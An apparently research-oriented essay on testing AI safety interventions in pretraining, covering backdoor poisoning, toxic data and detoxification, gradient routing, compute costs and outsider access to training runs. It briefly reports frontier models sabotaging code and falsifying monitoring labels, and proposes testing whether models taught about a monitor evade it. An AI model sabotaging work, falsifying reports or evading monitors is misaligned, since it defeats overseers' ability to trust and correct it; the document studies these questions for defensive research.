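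The last attack's failure shows why the training stage matters. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors survived safety training, but they had inserted theirs by fine-tuning finished models. When Zhang and colleagues put a comparable backdoor into pretraining, ordinary safety training removed it. This is only mildly reassuring, because their models had trained on 5% of the data in a full Olmo run and often wrote incoherent text after the trigger. A more capable model might have learned the behavior properly.

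In newer work, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether poisoned pretraining data can lead an agent to take a harmful action after its full training pipeline. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) uses Olmo-style models of four sizes to measure how much poisoned data damages a model's predictions on clean text. Little damage on clean text wouldn't rule out a backdoor, because the poisoned models in the two earlier studies wrote normally without the trigger.

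Filters may catch gibberish but miss false claims in good English, which look like ordinary web text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers put harmless backdoors into their own large training runs and check which ones survive. This would provide evidence at a scale outside researchers can't reach.

### When toxic text helps

Developers often filter abusive text out of pretraining data so that the model won't imitate it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, suspected that filtering makes abusive output harder to suppress later. They trained Olmo-1B on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and raised the share of posts from the forum 4chan from 0% to 25% of the data in steps of 5 percentage points. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so the training data grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained on each mix twice, with different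 random seeds.

Their explanation starts from the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in its internal activity. A network has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, and pushing the model away from one concept also disturbs others. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for concept i as

entanglement = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

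where each v is a direction of length 1. Zero means no overlap and 1 means that two concepts share a line. In a toy network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen very little of it will have no clean direction to suppress.

The larger models fit this account. Simple classifiers that read the activity of single attention heads recognized toxic text more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan than in the clean one. The team then tried to detoxify the models, partly by steering, which shifts the activity of 30 heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100:

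| Pretraining data | Treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% toxic | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
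| Clean | Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% toxic | Preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Toxic data made the model worse before treatment but better after it. The rows for preference training matter most in practice because developers routinely use that method. The advantage of steering varied with the prompts. Among treatments that did similar damage to ordinary text, the model trained on toxic data was clearly better on one set of prompts and about level on the other. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers gained only a point or two from the toxic data. With more than 10% toxic data, the steered models became more toxic again.

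Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with strings of characters designed to break their safeguards. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% of the time on the model trained with toxic data. With 200 prompts, a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

4chan posts differ from C4 in style and subject as well as toxicity, and the models that included them were trained on more tokens. Replacing the 4chan posts with the same amount of harmless forum text would show how much of the benefit comes from the toxicity itself.

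*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) makes the opposite recommendation, based on a much smaller corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences significantly reduced the models' bias and slightly lowered their performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance just as much but didn't reduce bias as much, so the toxicity itself mattered. The two results are compatible, because the BabyLM result concerns bias during pretraining, and Li's untreated models also got worse with toxic data. Filtering is therefore sensible for a base model that people will use as is, but more doubtful for one that will go through preference training.

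This argument is much weaker against removing dangerous knowledge, as in *Deep Ignorance*. A developer who fears that attackers will undo any suppression wants the model to lack the knowledge altogether, even though suppressing abuse requires a model that can recognize it. Text about misbehaving AI looks more like the toxic case, and Tice and colleagues draw that parallel to explain why adding good examples worked better than filtering.

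### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Gradient routing is a change to the training method that is meant to tolerate the dangerous documents a filter would miss. Instead of deleting text on a subject, it trains the model on the text but confines what the model learns to a small group of parameters, which the developer deletes afterwards. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced it, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking:

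1. Reserve a few parameters in every layer for the unwanted subject, for example one attention head in 32 and 64 of 4,096 units in the layer's other main part.
2. Divide the text into documents that are clearly on the subject, documents that are clearly not, and a large unlabelled remainder.
3. On documents about the subject, run the whole network and calculate the corrections as usual, but set them to zero for all unreserved parameters. Only the reserved ones change.
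4. On documents clearly about something else, switch the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
5. On unlabelled documents, train normally.
6. After training, set the reserved parameters to zero.

The method can tolerate missed documents because the reserved parameters, once they are good at predicting text on the subject, also help predict unlabelled documents about it. This lowers the prediction error on those documents, so there is less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In one experiment, they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of a 303-million-parameter model, and that dimension also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

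The team first compared gradient routing with filtering on 28-million-parameter models trained on children's stories, to remove stories about trees and forests. When the labels covered all of those stories, filtering was the most robust method. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more. But it also made the models worse at the remaining stories, in proportion to how much text the team had routed.

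In a test of the early version on a 0.7-billion-parameter model, deleting the region reserved for virology raised the loss by 1.69 on virology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, where performance was supposed to be preserved. After a little retraining on both kinds of text, the increases fell to 0.18 for virology and 0.03 for educational text. The virology knowledge was partly localized, but removing it selectively required this retraining.

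Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of missed labels more exactly. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of English and Spanish stories and tried to remove the Spanish. When the labels missed a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, the finished model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage into the parameters they kept was therefore equivalent to less than 1% of the missed text. If they had used the same labels to filter the data instead, all of the missed text would have contributed to the finished model's Spanish. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

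Their more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove and Wikipedia's own classifier as the source of labels. At the same level of general ability, masking left the model worse at biology than did either of two filters, one for biology alone and one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The price was about 5% more compute for the same general ability. The masked model resisted fine-tuning about as well as the filtered ones:

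| Method | Biology tokens needed to restore the knowledge |
|---|---|
| A leading method for removing knowledge after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

All these results measure loss on text, because the models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous knowledge. Like filtering, masking is vulnerable to dangerous text in the prompt.

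The largest models trained this way have 5 billion parameters. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a small separate module for each restricted subject, so that a developer could switch each one on for approved users. Their main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model, 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run produced a model that could replace five filtered ones. Between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, the method gave results close to those of data filtering, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened with size. When labels were incomplete, the method removed far more knowledge of the restricted subjects than filtering did.

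That is the best evidence so far that the approach still works at larger scales, but its claims of robustness rest on a fine-tuning attack that used only about half a million tokens, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. A developer who publishes the weights would also have to delete the modules first, so approved users could not get them from the same download.

Two other 2026 studies reuse the masking method. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts in a mixture-of-experts model. It starts from an existing model and freezes the shared parameters, so it avoids pretraining but can't show what a model trained this way from the start would be like. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varies the share of training steps that use masking, from none to all, to produce six models in which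 two subjects overlap to different degrees. It concludes that overlap makes removing knowledge afterwards more damaging, which fits Li's account of why toxicity is hard to suppress in a model whose training data contained little of it.

### Models built to be easier to interpret

Other researchers change the network so that people can see why it makes a prediction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) passes predictions through a layer of named concepts, so that anyone can calculate how much each concept contributed. It also changes the training objective so that the model learns to handle missing input. People often explain a prediction by removing part of the input and seeing what changes, but the result is misleading if the model wasn't trained on input with parts removed. The argument for adding these constraints during pretraining is that they shape the model's concepts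 as they form, whereas fine-tuning has to rearrange existing ones.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) makes such a comparison on a small scale, between a plain GPT-2-style model with 4.2 million parameters and four concept-based versions. All five models have four layers and were trained with the same settings for 5,000 steps, or about 82 million tokens. The concept-based versions have between 4.9 million and 9.8 million parameters, so any difference in quality partly reflects size. Models this small can show only that a design trains properly.

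### Whose code and whose computers

The hours below are for the largest single run in each experiment. They come from the six-operations rule at 40% utilization, except for Li's, which is the reported maximum.

| Experiment | Code or recipe | H100-hours | Who supplied the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, from scratch | Attack code and data withheld for safety | 14,000 | Probably Anthropic, whose researchers ran it |
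| Souly and colleagues, 300 resumed steps | Pythia | 20 | A publicly funded British university cluster |
| Zhang and colleagues | Olmo code and data | 3,000 | A company cluster, probably Meta's |
| Li and colleagues | Olmo-1B | 190 | Harvard's Kempner Institute |
| Shilov and colleagues, Wikipedia | Their own public code | 4 | Anthropic's fellowship program |
| Roland and colleagues, 5 billion parameters | Public datasets | 2,100 | Probably AE Studio, the company that led the work |

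Grants from the MATS research program, Manifund and the Long Term Future Fund supported the original gradient routing work, whose code is also public.

The poisoning studies were expensive mainly because they needed so many runs. Training all 72 models in the 2025 study would take about 180,000 H100-hours, or $600,000 at the median rental price. The Wikipedia experiment would cost an outsider very little to repeat, even though the formula underestimates the cost of such small runs. One run of the 5-billion-parameter model would cost about $7,000, so a university group could test whether the knowledge removed from it stays removed under a much longer attack.

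## Interventions that outside budgets cannot test

The largest controlled pretraining experiments of known size, such as those on data filtering and on text about AI, used about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP per arm. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 22,000 times as much as one of those arms and about 200 times as much as Marin's 535B run. At 40% utilization, one arm of that size would take

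5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1.42 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 350 million H100-hours

or $0.7–1.1 billion at $2–3 an hour.

The estimates for closed models are rough. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but calls the figure speculative and gives a likely range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. Even the bottom of that range is 20 times the compute of Marin's largest run. As far as we know, nobody has published an estimate for the leading closed models of 2026, and a reliable one may not exist. Epoch AI had announced no new record in its *Data Insights* as of mid-November 2026.

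The gap has probably grown since Grok 4's release in 2025. Epoch AI finds that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. However, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 wasn't judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, which gives companies a reason to use their compute for something other than larger runs. Even so, Grok 4 is unlikely to remain an outlier. Extrapolating from past trends, Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

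### Four obstacles, and only some of them are about money

Some behaviors appear only in highly capable models. In July 2026, Anthropic described frontier models from several companies sabotaging code and falsifying labels used to monitor AI systems. A 6.9-billion-parameter model can't carry out such sabotage, so comparing two models of that size would reveal nothing about it. Small models can also lack ordinary knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on medical tests after training on general web text. They had to switch to an educational selection so that the unfiltered model would have enough medical knowledge for filtering to remove.

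Other effects matter only if they last through large-scale reinforcement learning, which outside budgets cannot cover. An outsider can continue training a small base model on a billion tokens of documents for about $100, but a company's later reinforcement learning may run for weeks on thousands of chips.

Secrecy also limits what outsiders can test. The LessWrong post *Let's have more partial insiders* lists resources that a company's employees may be able to use and outsiders usually can't, including the pretraining data, reward models, reinforcement learning environments, and the model's internals at different checkpoints. Baines and colleagues based their experiment on public descriptions. When a technique fails in an experiment like that, a company can always reply that its own version works.

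Finally, a convincing comparison takes several large runs. Baines and colleagues used one seed for most of their model and data combinations because further midtraining runs cost too much. Four runs the size of Marin's 535B run, with two seeds for each of two arms, would cost roughly $28–42 million.

The companies face this last problem too, since presumably none of them would spend a billion dollars on a control model that it didn't intend to release. According to Transformer, they put a great deal of compute into experiments that show which training recipe works best, and only then commit to a long run. Outsiders therefore lack this series of medium-sized runs more than they lack a pair of runs at Grok 4's size. Seen this way, the gap looks easier to close, because medium-sized runs cost millions of dollars instead of billions.

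### Four questions and what it would cost to start answering them

The table gives the smallest experiment that seems likely to be informative for each question. Its figures are based on 40% utilization for dense models and 20% for mixture-of-experts models, which is close to what Marin achieved with its largest one. They cover only GPU time for the training runs.

| Question | Smallest informative experiment | H100-hours | Cost at $2–3 an hour |
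|---|---|---|---|
| Does filtering cost a frontier model useful science? | Filtered versions of Delphi's runs at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP | 80,000 | $160,000–240,000 |
| Does alignment pretraining survive long agentic training? | Two arms with two seeds each, all given three weeks of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs | 450,000 | $0.9–1.4 million |
| Does a model kept ignorant of oversight methods behave differently? | Six copies of an open-weight model, three of which read about an invented monitoring method | 3,000 | $6,000–9,000 |
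| Does a new architecture stay competitive? | The new design trained at Delphi's budgets, from the smallest to the largest | 80,000 | $160,000–240,000 |

### Filtering and useful science

The filtering experiments found small side effects, but they used small models. Two studies of a different kind of filter give some reason to doubt that the side effects will stay small in larger models.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked web text by its similarity to the material used to test the models, and trained them on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of it. With little compute, the strictest filter gave the best scores. As compute grew, progressively lighter filters overtook it. The shift was much more gradual when a model of fixed size trained for longer, so model size seems to be the main cause. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri (2026) studied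 training with a great deal of compute and limited data, and concluded that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

Both studies concern quality filters, which can discard most of the available text, while the strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed less than a tenth. They show that discarding text can do more harm as model size grows, because a larger model can learn from text that a smaller one can't use. They don't show that a safety filter will harm a large model, but a filter that appears harmless at 7 billion parameters might remove text that a frontier model would have used.

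Delphi's models can serve as the unfiltered baseline, so an outsider would only have to train the filtered models, using the same settings and suitable replacement text. The outsider could then compare the two sets' loss on harmless virology and genetics. If the gap stays level or shrinks from 10²¹ to 10²³ FLOP, filtering is less likely to have a large hidden drawback. Repeating the 10²¹ run with another seed takes only about 700 H100-hours, so the team can at least measure the noise at that scale.

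This experiment would still measure only how well a model predicts scientific text and answers exam questions, not how useful it is to a working scientist. Testing usefulness would require a model that scientists want to use. A filtered repeat of Marin's 535B run might be enough. It would take about 3.5 million H100-hours, or $7–10 million.

### Alignment pretraining and long agentic training

OpenAI tested this with reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning, and found little lasting benefit for agents. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic did find lasting gains. Outside researchers have published much shorter tests.

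Baines and colleagues midtrained a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on their documents about fair-minded dispatchers, then added the resulting change in weights to the public assistant version. When the model then learned the task from ambiguous worked examples, the documents gave a 34% uplift in choices that followed the charter. When it instead learned the task through reinforcement learning, without reasoning before it answered, the difference from a control model was only 8%. A version that reasoned before answering lost a little of its uplift over 256 steps. It often reasoned about ideas from the charter, sometimes quoting it verbatim, but still chose the cheaper crew.

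*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes an open midtraining recipe meant to improve coding agents. To check whether the gains last, its team ran 20 steps of reinforcement learning with one seed. The midtrained model started about two points ahead on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and kept that lead. On a second test, of work in a computer terminal, the ordinary model's score fell from 46.1% to 39.3%, a drop of only six tasks, while the midtrained model's score held steady. The team writes that 20 steps are too few to show whether midtraining increases what reinforcement learning can add.

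Geodesic Research, which includes several people who worked on alignment pretraining, is preparing a much harder test. It thinks that long reinforcement learning for capabilities may be the most critical source of misalignment, and that Anthropic's study didn't use a training setup designed to provoke misalignment or include enough detail for others to repeat it. The group plans to midtrain and fine-tune large open-weight models, then train them with agentic reinforcement learning like that used in production. It mostly uses Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token.

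The experiment in the table is as long as the extra training that produced Olmo 3.1 Think. Isambard, the British supercomputer that Geodesic uses, has about 5,000 GPUs, and the four runs would occupy all of it for about four days. That is a lot of computing time for a university group but possible for a well-funded nonprofit with access to public supercomputers. Comparing documents with another method, such as rewarding good traits directly as in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), would require at least one more arm.

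A negative result would be more informative than a positive one. If three weeks of training removed the effect, a longer run of the same kind probably wouldn't restore it. If the effect survived, outsiders still couldn't rule out that companies' training would remove it, because they don't know how long that training lasts or which tasks it includes. If a company spent a tenth of Grok 4's compute on reinforcement learning, matching that would take 35 million H100-hours, or $70–105 million, for each arm of the experiment.

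### Keeping a model ignorant of oversight

Tice and colleagues did not test their idea of filtering out texts on how developers monitor a model's reasoning. A proper test is hard because it requires a model that is capable enough to evade a monitor but was never trained on texts about monitoring, and every strong open-weight model has presumably been trained on many such texts.

Inventing a monitoring method avoids part of this problem. Baines and colleagues used a fictional trading world for a similar reason, to keep associations from pretraining from interfering. A team could write documents that explain in detail how a fictitious monitor works and what it misses, then midtrain three copies of Nemotron 3 Super on them. Three other copies would train on the same amount of text about an unrelated invented system. The team would then give all six copies tasks that reward cheating and tell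 them that this monitor is watching. If the informed copies evade it more often, training on text about oversight does help a model avoid it. Each copy takes about 500 H100-hours for a billion tokens of midtraining and 4 billion of fine-tuning.

This test is cheap enough that somebody should try it. But it measures what happens when a model learns about one monitor, while the proposal is to keep a model from learning about monitoring at all. Such a model might still infer that somebody is probably reading its output, since its training data would show that companies log what their software does. It might also read about monitoring during a web search.

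Removing the subject from all of pretraining requires training from scratch. Repeating Marin's Snowball run on filtered data would take about 170,000 H100-hours, or $340,000–510,000, and the post-training code is also public. But Snowball may be too weak to attempt to evade a monitor at all. If neither the original nor the filtered model made an attempt, comparing them would not show whether filtering affects evasion.

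### Whether a new architecture stays competitive

Some safety proposals, such as removable modules and layers of named concepts, change the network itself. A company is unlikely to adopt one that makes its models noticeably worse for the same compute, so their inventors have to show that the penalty is small and stays small as models grow.

A team could train the new design at Delphi's small budgets, fit a curve, write down a forecast, and then train single models at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. The largest run would use almost 90% of the total compute. The team could then compare its results with Delphi's published curve for a dense model. Delphi's forecast was accurate enough to reveal a difference of roughly 10% in compute, so the comparison should reveal whether the new design needs a fifth more compute, if it scales as predictably as Delphi did. The new design will probably need its own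 rule for the learning rate, and finding one could easily double the total compute.

That leaves a factor of 5,000 between the largest run and Grok 4. The advantage of the best new optimizers over the standard one shrank noticeably over a much smaller range, and the penalty of a new architecture could grow or shrink. That penalty could also depend on the chips. Marin's mixture-of-experts trial achieved only about half of its theoretical saving on real hardware.

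Outsiders also don't know what architectures AI companies already use, so a new design can beat every open baseline and still be worse than those. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the delay before two GPT-5.6 models begin to answer grows with the square of the prompt's length, while for Claude 5 models it grows almost in proportion. The companies apparently handle long texts in different ways, but outsiders have to infer this from response times.

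### How far open models close the gap

Compute is a poor measure of what outsiders can study. They can download open models without paying for the pretraining, and these models keep reaching capabilities that only the leading companies' models had a short time before. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, scores as high as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Geodesic Research rates Nemotron 3 Super as roughly equal to OpenAI's o4-mini, the class of model OpenAI used in its midtraining study.

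This is a strong reply for questions about behaviors that capable models show. It doesn't help with questions about what a model would be like without certain text, because an open-weight model has already been pretrained. The six-month lag also applies only to hacking and might differ for deception or long-term planning.

Midtraining such models is also affordable. Midtraining Nemotron 3 Super on a billion tokens takes about 100 H100-hours at 20% utilization, although the training state would fill the memory of at least 24 H100s. Geodesic Research has moved away from full pretraining for this reason. It found that midtraining can be sufficient and lets it work with more capable models. Frontier companies also told it they could adopt a midtraining method more easily than one that requires training a new model from scratch.

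Further training of an existing model seems the right way to test added text in most cases. It can't reveal benefits that depend on adding the text early, such as those in the experiment with first-person comments on pretraining documents. O'Brien, who works at Geodesic, points out that further training should include some of the data the model has already seen, or the model may forget earlier skills. Outsiders often overlook this, and secret training data is hard to match exactly, though he thinks text from Common Crawl is a reasonable guess.

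Compute is not always what limits a group. Geodesic Research had about $500,000 worth of H100 time from the UK AI Security Institute for the first quarter of 2026, enough for any row of the table except the one on reinforcement learning. In its funding application, it said that its bottleneck was staff. Since then, Claude Fable's safeguards have flagged some of O'Brien's requests for help making training code faster, though he doesn't yet know how much this will slow his work.

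The remaining argument is that trends in small models may continue at larger scales. Rathi and Radford found that filtering grew steadily more effective with model size across the range they tested, and Delphi shows that loss, at least, can be forecast well. If safety effects are as predictable, researchers can estimate them without a billion-dollar control arm.

There is little evidence that results from small training runs hold at frontier scale. Rathi and Radford's largest run used less than a millionth of Grok 4's compute, and the best strength for a quality filter changed over a far smaller range of compute. Small models can also miss an effect altogether. Baines and colleagues found that up to 50 million tokens of midtraining made no difference to the choices of a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, although the same method worked at 12 billion parameters and above. A team with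 the budget to test only the smallest model would have concluded that midtraining does nothing. Tice and colleagues say that nobody knows how interventions like theirs scale, including whether a larger model needs the same number of documents or a number that grows with the rest of the data.

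## Ways to give outsiders access to larger training runs

Outside researchers can study larger runs than they can pay for if a company, a nonprofit or a government shares one with them. How much they can learn depends on how much of the run they control. They may only receive checkpoints, or they may be able to add data to a run that somebody else is training anyway. In other cases, they may specify an experimental arm for the developer to train, or train the model themselves on borrowed chips.

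### Receiving checkpoints

Anyone can download Olmo's and Marin's checkpoints without applying. Closed companies mostly share finished models. A January 2025 update to *AI labs can boost external safety research* lists two OpenAI programs, one for early safety testing and one for research on reinforcement fine-tuning, and neither lets outsiders change pretraining. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Model access for third parties* recalls that outsiders could once get access to GPT-4's base model by sending a Slack message. The commenter says most chose not to because the finished assistant was much more useful.

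Checkpoints from a training run can show when a behavior appeared. To find out what caused it, researchers have to resume training from a checkpoint on different data, and few outsiders have enough chips to do that with a very large model.

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring every company that releases a frontier model to publish a small version of it, called an analog model. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, a similar architecture, and the same training data and objective. The company would finish it by distillation, or training it to imitate the larger model. Within one to three months of deploying the frontier model, the company would have to release the analog's weights, the training scripts and a general description of the data. The scheme would be voluntary in its first year. As far as we know, no AI company has responded publicly.

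They estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost $92,759, including 5,700 GPU-hours of pretraining at about $12 an hour. That is far too few hours to train it on a frontier model's data. At 40% utilization, 5,700 H100-hours would train a dense model of that size on about 170 billion tokens. Marin 8B trained on 12.75 trillion, which would take about 430,000 H100-hours by the same calculation, or $0.9–1.3 million at $2–3 an hour. A company that can afford a run like Grok 4's could easily pay that too, so the error is a weak argument against the proposal.

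A bigger weakness is the assumption that findings in small models carry over to large ones. In the two main experiments that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers changed one model's behavior by shifting its internal activity in a certain direction, then translated that direction for use in a larger model. The largest jump was from 1 billion parameters to 8 billion, a factor of eight, whereas an analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than its frontier model. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviors may appear only at frontier scale.

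The proposal would also do little for pretraining experiments. Companies would publish one model and only describe its data, so outsiders couldn't retrain it with a subject left out. Requiring companies to publish two analogs, one trained with an intervention and one without, would give outsiders a controlled comparison for about twice the price.

### Adding data to someone else's run

A developer who is already training a model can mix in some documents from outside researchers. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) tested how well one run can serve several experiments. They retrained Ai2's smallest Olmo 2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens and altered 1.8% of the data for ten experiments. The experiments included planting backdoors, inserting test questions, and teaching the model facts about invented entities. They used Ai2's original model as the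 baseline.

Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, including Zhang and colleagues' work on poisoning, and all five produced similar results. The model's general performance barely changed. Assuming six operations per parameter per training token, the run takes about 1,300 H100-hours, so ten separate runs would have taken about 13,000.

Experiments that share a run can interfere with one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk checked for this in advance by continuing to pretrain an existing checkpoint on the experimental data, and found negligible interactions. But most of their experiments concerned separate facts and passages. Documents meant to change a model's general behavior, like those of Tice and colleagues, seem much more likely to affect everything else in the run. An experiment that filters out a whole subject can't share a run with any experiment that needs the removed text.

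Adding data also leaves the researcher without a control model, unless the developer has trained one. To study individual facts or passages, the researcher can choose at random which to insert, then compare the model's results on those with its results on the ones left out, as the Hubble team did. That doesn't work for studying effects on a model's general character, since the run produces only one model.

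Bordt and Pawelczyk trained their own models, so their study shows that the method works, but not that a developer would agree to it. Marin comes closest to offering this kind of access. On its community page, it invites people to give its models new capabilities by uploading a dataset to its "datashop" or writing a prompt that picks out suitable text. We know of no public equivalent at a closed company. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large runs. This would be a natural first use of such a program, because a backdoor needs very little text and its trigger keeps the effect out of ordinary use.

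### Specifying an arm that the developer trains

Most pretraining interventions need a second model. Marin has a written procedure for experiments, and it invites outsiders to contribute:

1. The researcher opens an issue, a public discussion page on GitHub. It describes the change, the size and length of the runs, the measures and the expected result, which serves as a preregistration.
2. The researcher submits code with a tiny test that runs on one local GPU, and does a dry run of the full experiment to estimate its cost.
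3. A reviewer checks the code, the test result and the cost.
4. If the reviewer approves, the full experiment runs, and anyone can follow the logs.
5. The researcher adds the results and analysis to the issue.

Newcomers to Marin should ask whether a change is wanted before they write the code. Marin accepts work done with the help of AI agents, but not code that an agent produced in one attempt, since its own agents could do the same. The guidelines give the example of training 1.4-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens. Each of these models takes about 170 H100-hours to train, so a request for that much compute is much more realistic than a request for a second 535B run.

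Results obtained this way are unusually easy to check. According to Marin's *Experiments*, every experiment has its own code file, numbered to match its issue, and a page that links to the training logs. An unwelcome result would therefore stay visible. But Marin still decides which experiments to run, and no outside safety group appears to have used the procedure for a large comparison yet.

Closed companies have trained models for studies that involved outsiders. Anthropic probably supplied the compute for Souly and colleagues' poisoning study, and OpenAI designed its own experiment to test Tice and colleagues' documents. Companies evidently run such tests when their own researchers are interested. Neither case gave outsiders a way to request a test that the company would rather not run.

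There are hardly any proposals for giving outsiders this access. We know of no published, named proposal that asks companies to train paired frontier models with and without an intervention, to release intermediate checkpoints to vetted researchers, or to reserve compute for outside designs. Two forum posts come close. *Let's have more partial insiders* lists permission to edit training data among the things companies could grant to non-employees. It also advises researchers with promising results on open-weight models to ask a company to let them repeat the work on its closed models. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* suggests that interpretability researchers could send a company code to run on its private models and get the results back. Researchers could send a data filter or a set of documents in the same way.

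Reserving some compute for outside researchers would cost a large developer little. A thousandth of Grok 4's training compute is 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 350,000 H100-hours. That would be enough for 21 experimental arms the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, or five the size of Delphi's largest model.

### Running the training on borrowed chips

Researchers who run the training themselves choose the data, the code and the comparison, and no developer has to approve the design. This gives the best evidence about causes, but so far only for fairly small models. EleutherAI worked this way with the UK AI Security Institute on *Deep Ignorance*, and Geodesic Research later did the same in its study of text about AI.

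A small group like Geodesic may need several funders. Its two founders started with project grants of $210,000 from the foundation Open Philanthropy and $124,660 from the institute, then set up the organization in Cambridge, England, in July 2025. The institute also provided the $500,000 worth of computing time. Geodesic asked for $450,000 on Manifund to pay its staff for six months, with about $330,000 for three researchers and $120,000 for someone to handle hiring, contracts and restructuring. It has since announced a larger grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), "pending final logistics", and plans to hire four more technical staff and acquire a second cluster.

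The group also has close links with the people it hopes to influence. The institute lists the paper by Tice and colleagues among its own research, and David Africa, a co-author, is Geodesic's research sponsor there. Researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic advise the group, partly on how to design experiments that their companies would find persuasive. Geodesic says it stayed independent so that it could publish every detail. In its funding application, it said it could fail if its results did not hold in larger models or if companies never used them.

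Most groups have no such partner and would have to apply for public computing time. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three routes to the British supercomputer Isambard-AI through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. The earlier estimates for H100s also apply to its GPUs:

| Route | Open to | GPU-hours | Time limit | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
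| Gateway | UK researchers in universities, companies and other organizations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Over 100 runs of a 1B model on 20 billion tokens |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK organizations | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | One 6.9B arm on 550 billion tokens |
| AI Open Access | Researchers and developers in the UK | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | From three such arms to the main stage of Olmo 3 32B |

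The $410,000 project's 131,000 GPU-hours would fit easily into an AI Open Access award, but winning one would be harder. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* prioritises AI for science, in fields such as fusion, materials and medical research, and doesn't mention AI safety. A safety team would have to present its work as something else, perhaps as new algorithms for scientific discovery or as engineering biology.

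Each applicant must also review up to five other applications, and UKRI rejects the application of anyone who fails to do so on time. UKRI sorts the applications into three tiers and can choose partly by lottery, but only among those that pass a quality threshold. The lead on an academic project must be at least a lecturer or the equivalent, which rules out most doctoral students. The government can pause a project to make room for urgent national work, so a team should save full checkpoints often.

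According to ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research*, the last call closed on 17 July 2026. The government's *AI Open Access call* lists a total budget of up to 8 million GPU-hours, which is about a sixth of what Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs could provide in a year and enough for only five projects of the largest size. A team waiting for another call could start with a small award through the Gateway route, which UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* recommends for benchmarking code before a larger application. Applicants to the larger scheme are also asked for evidence of previous GPU use.

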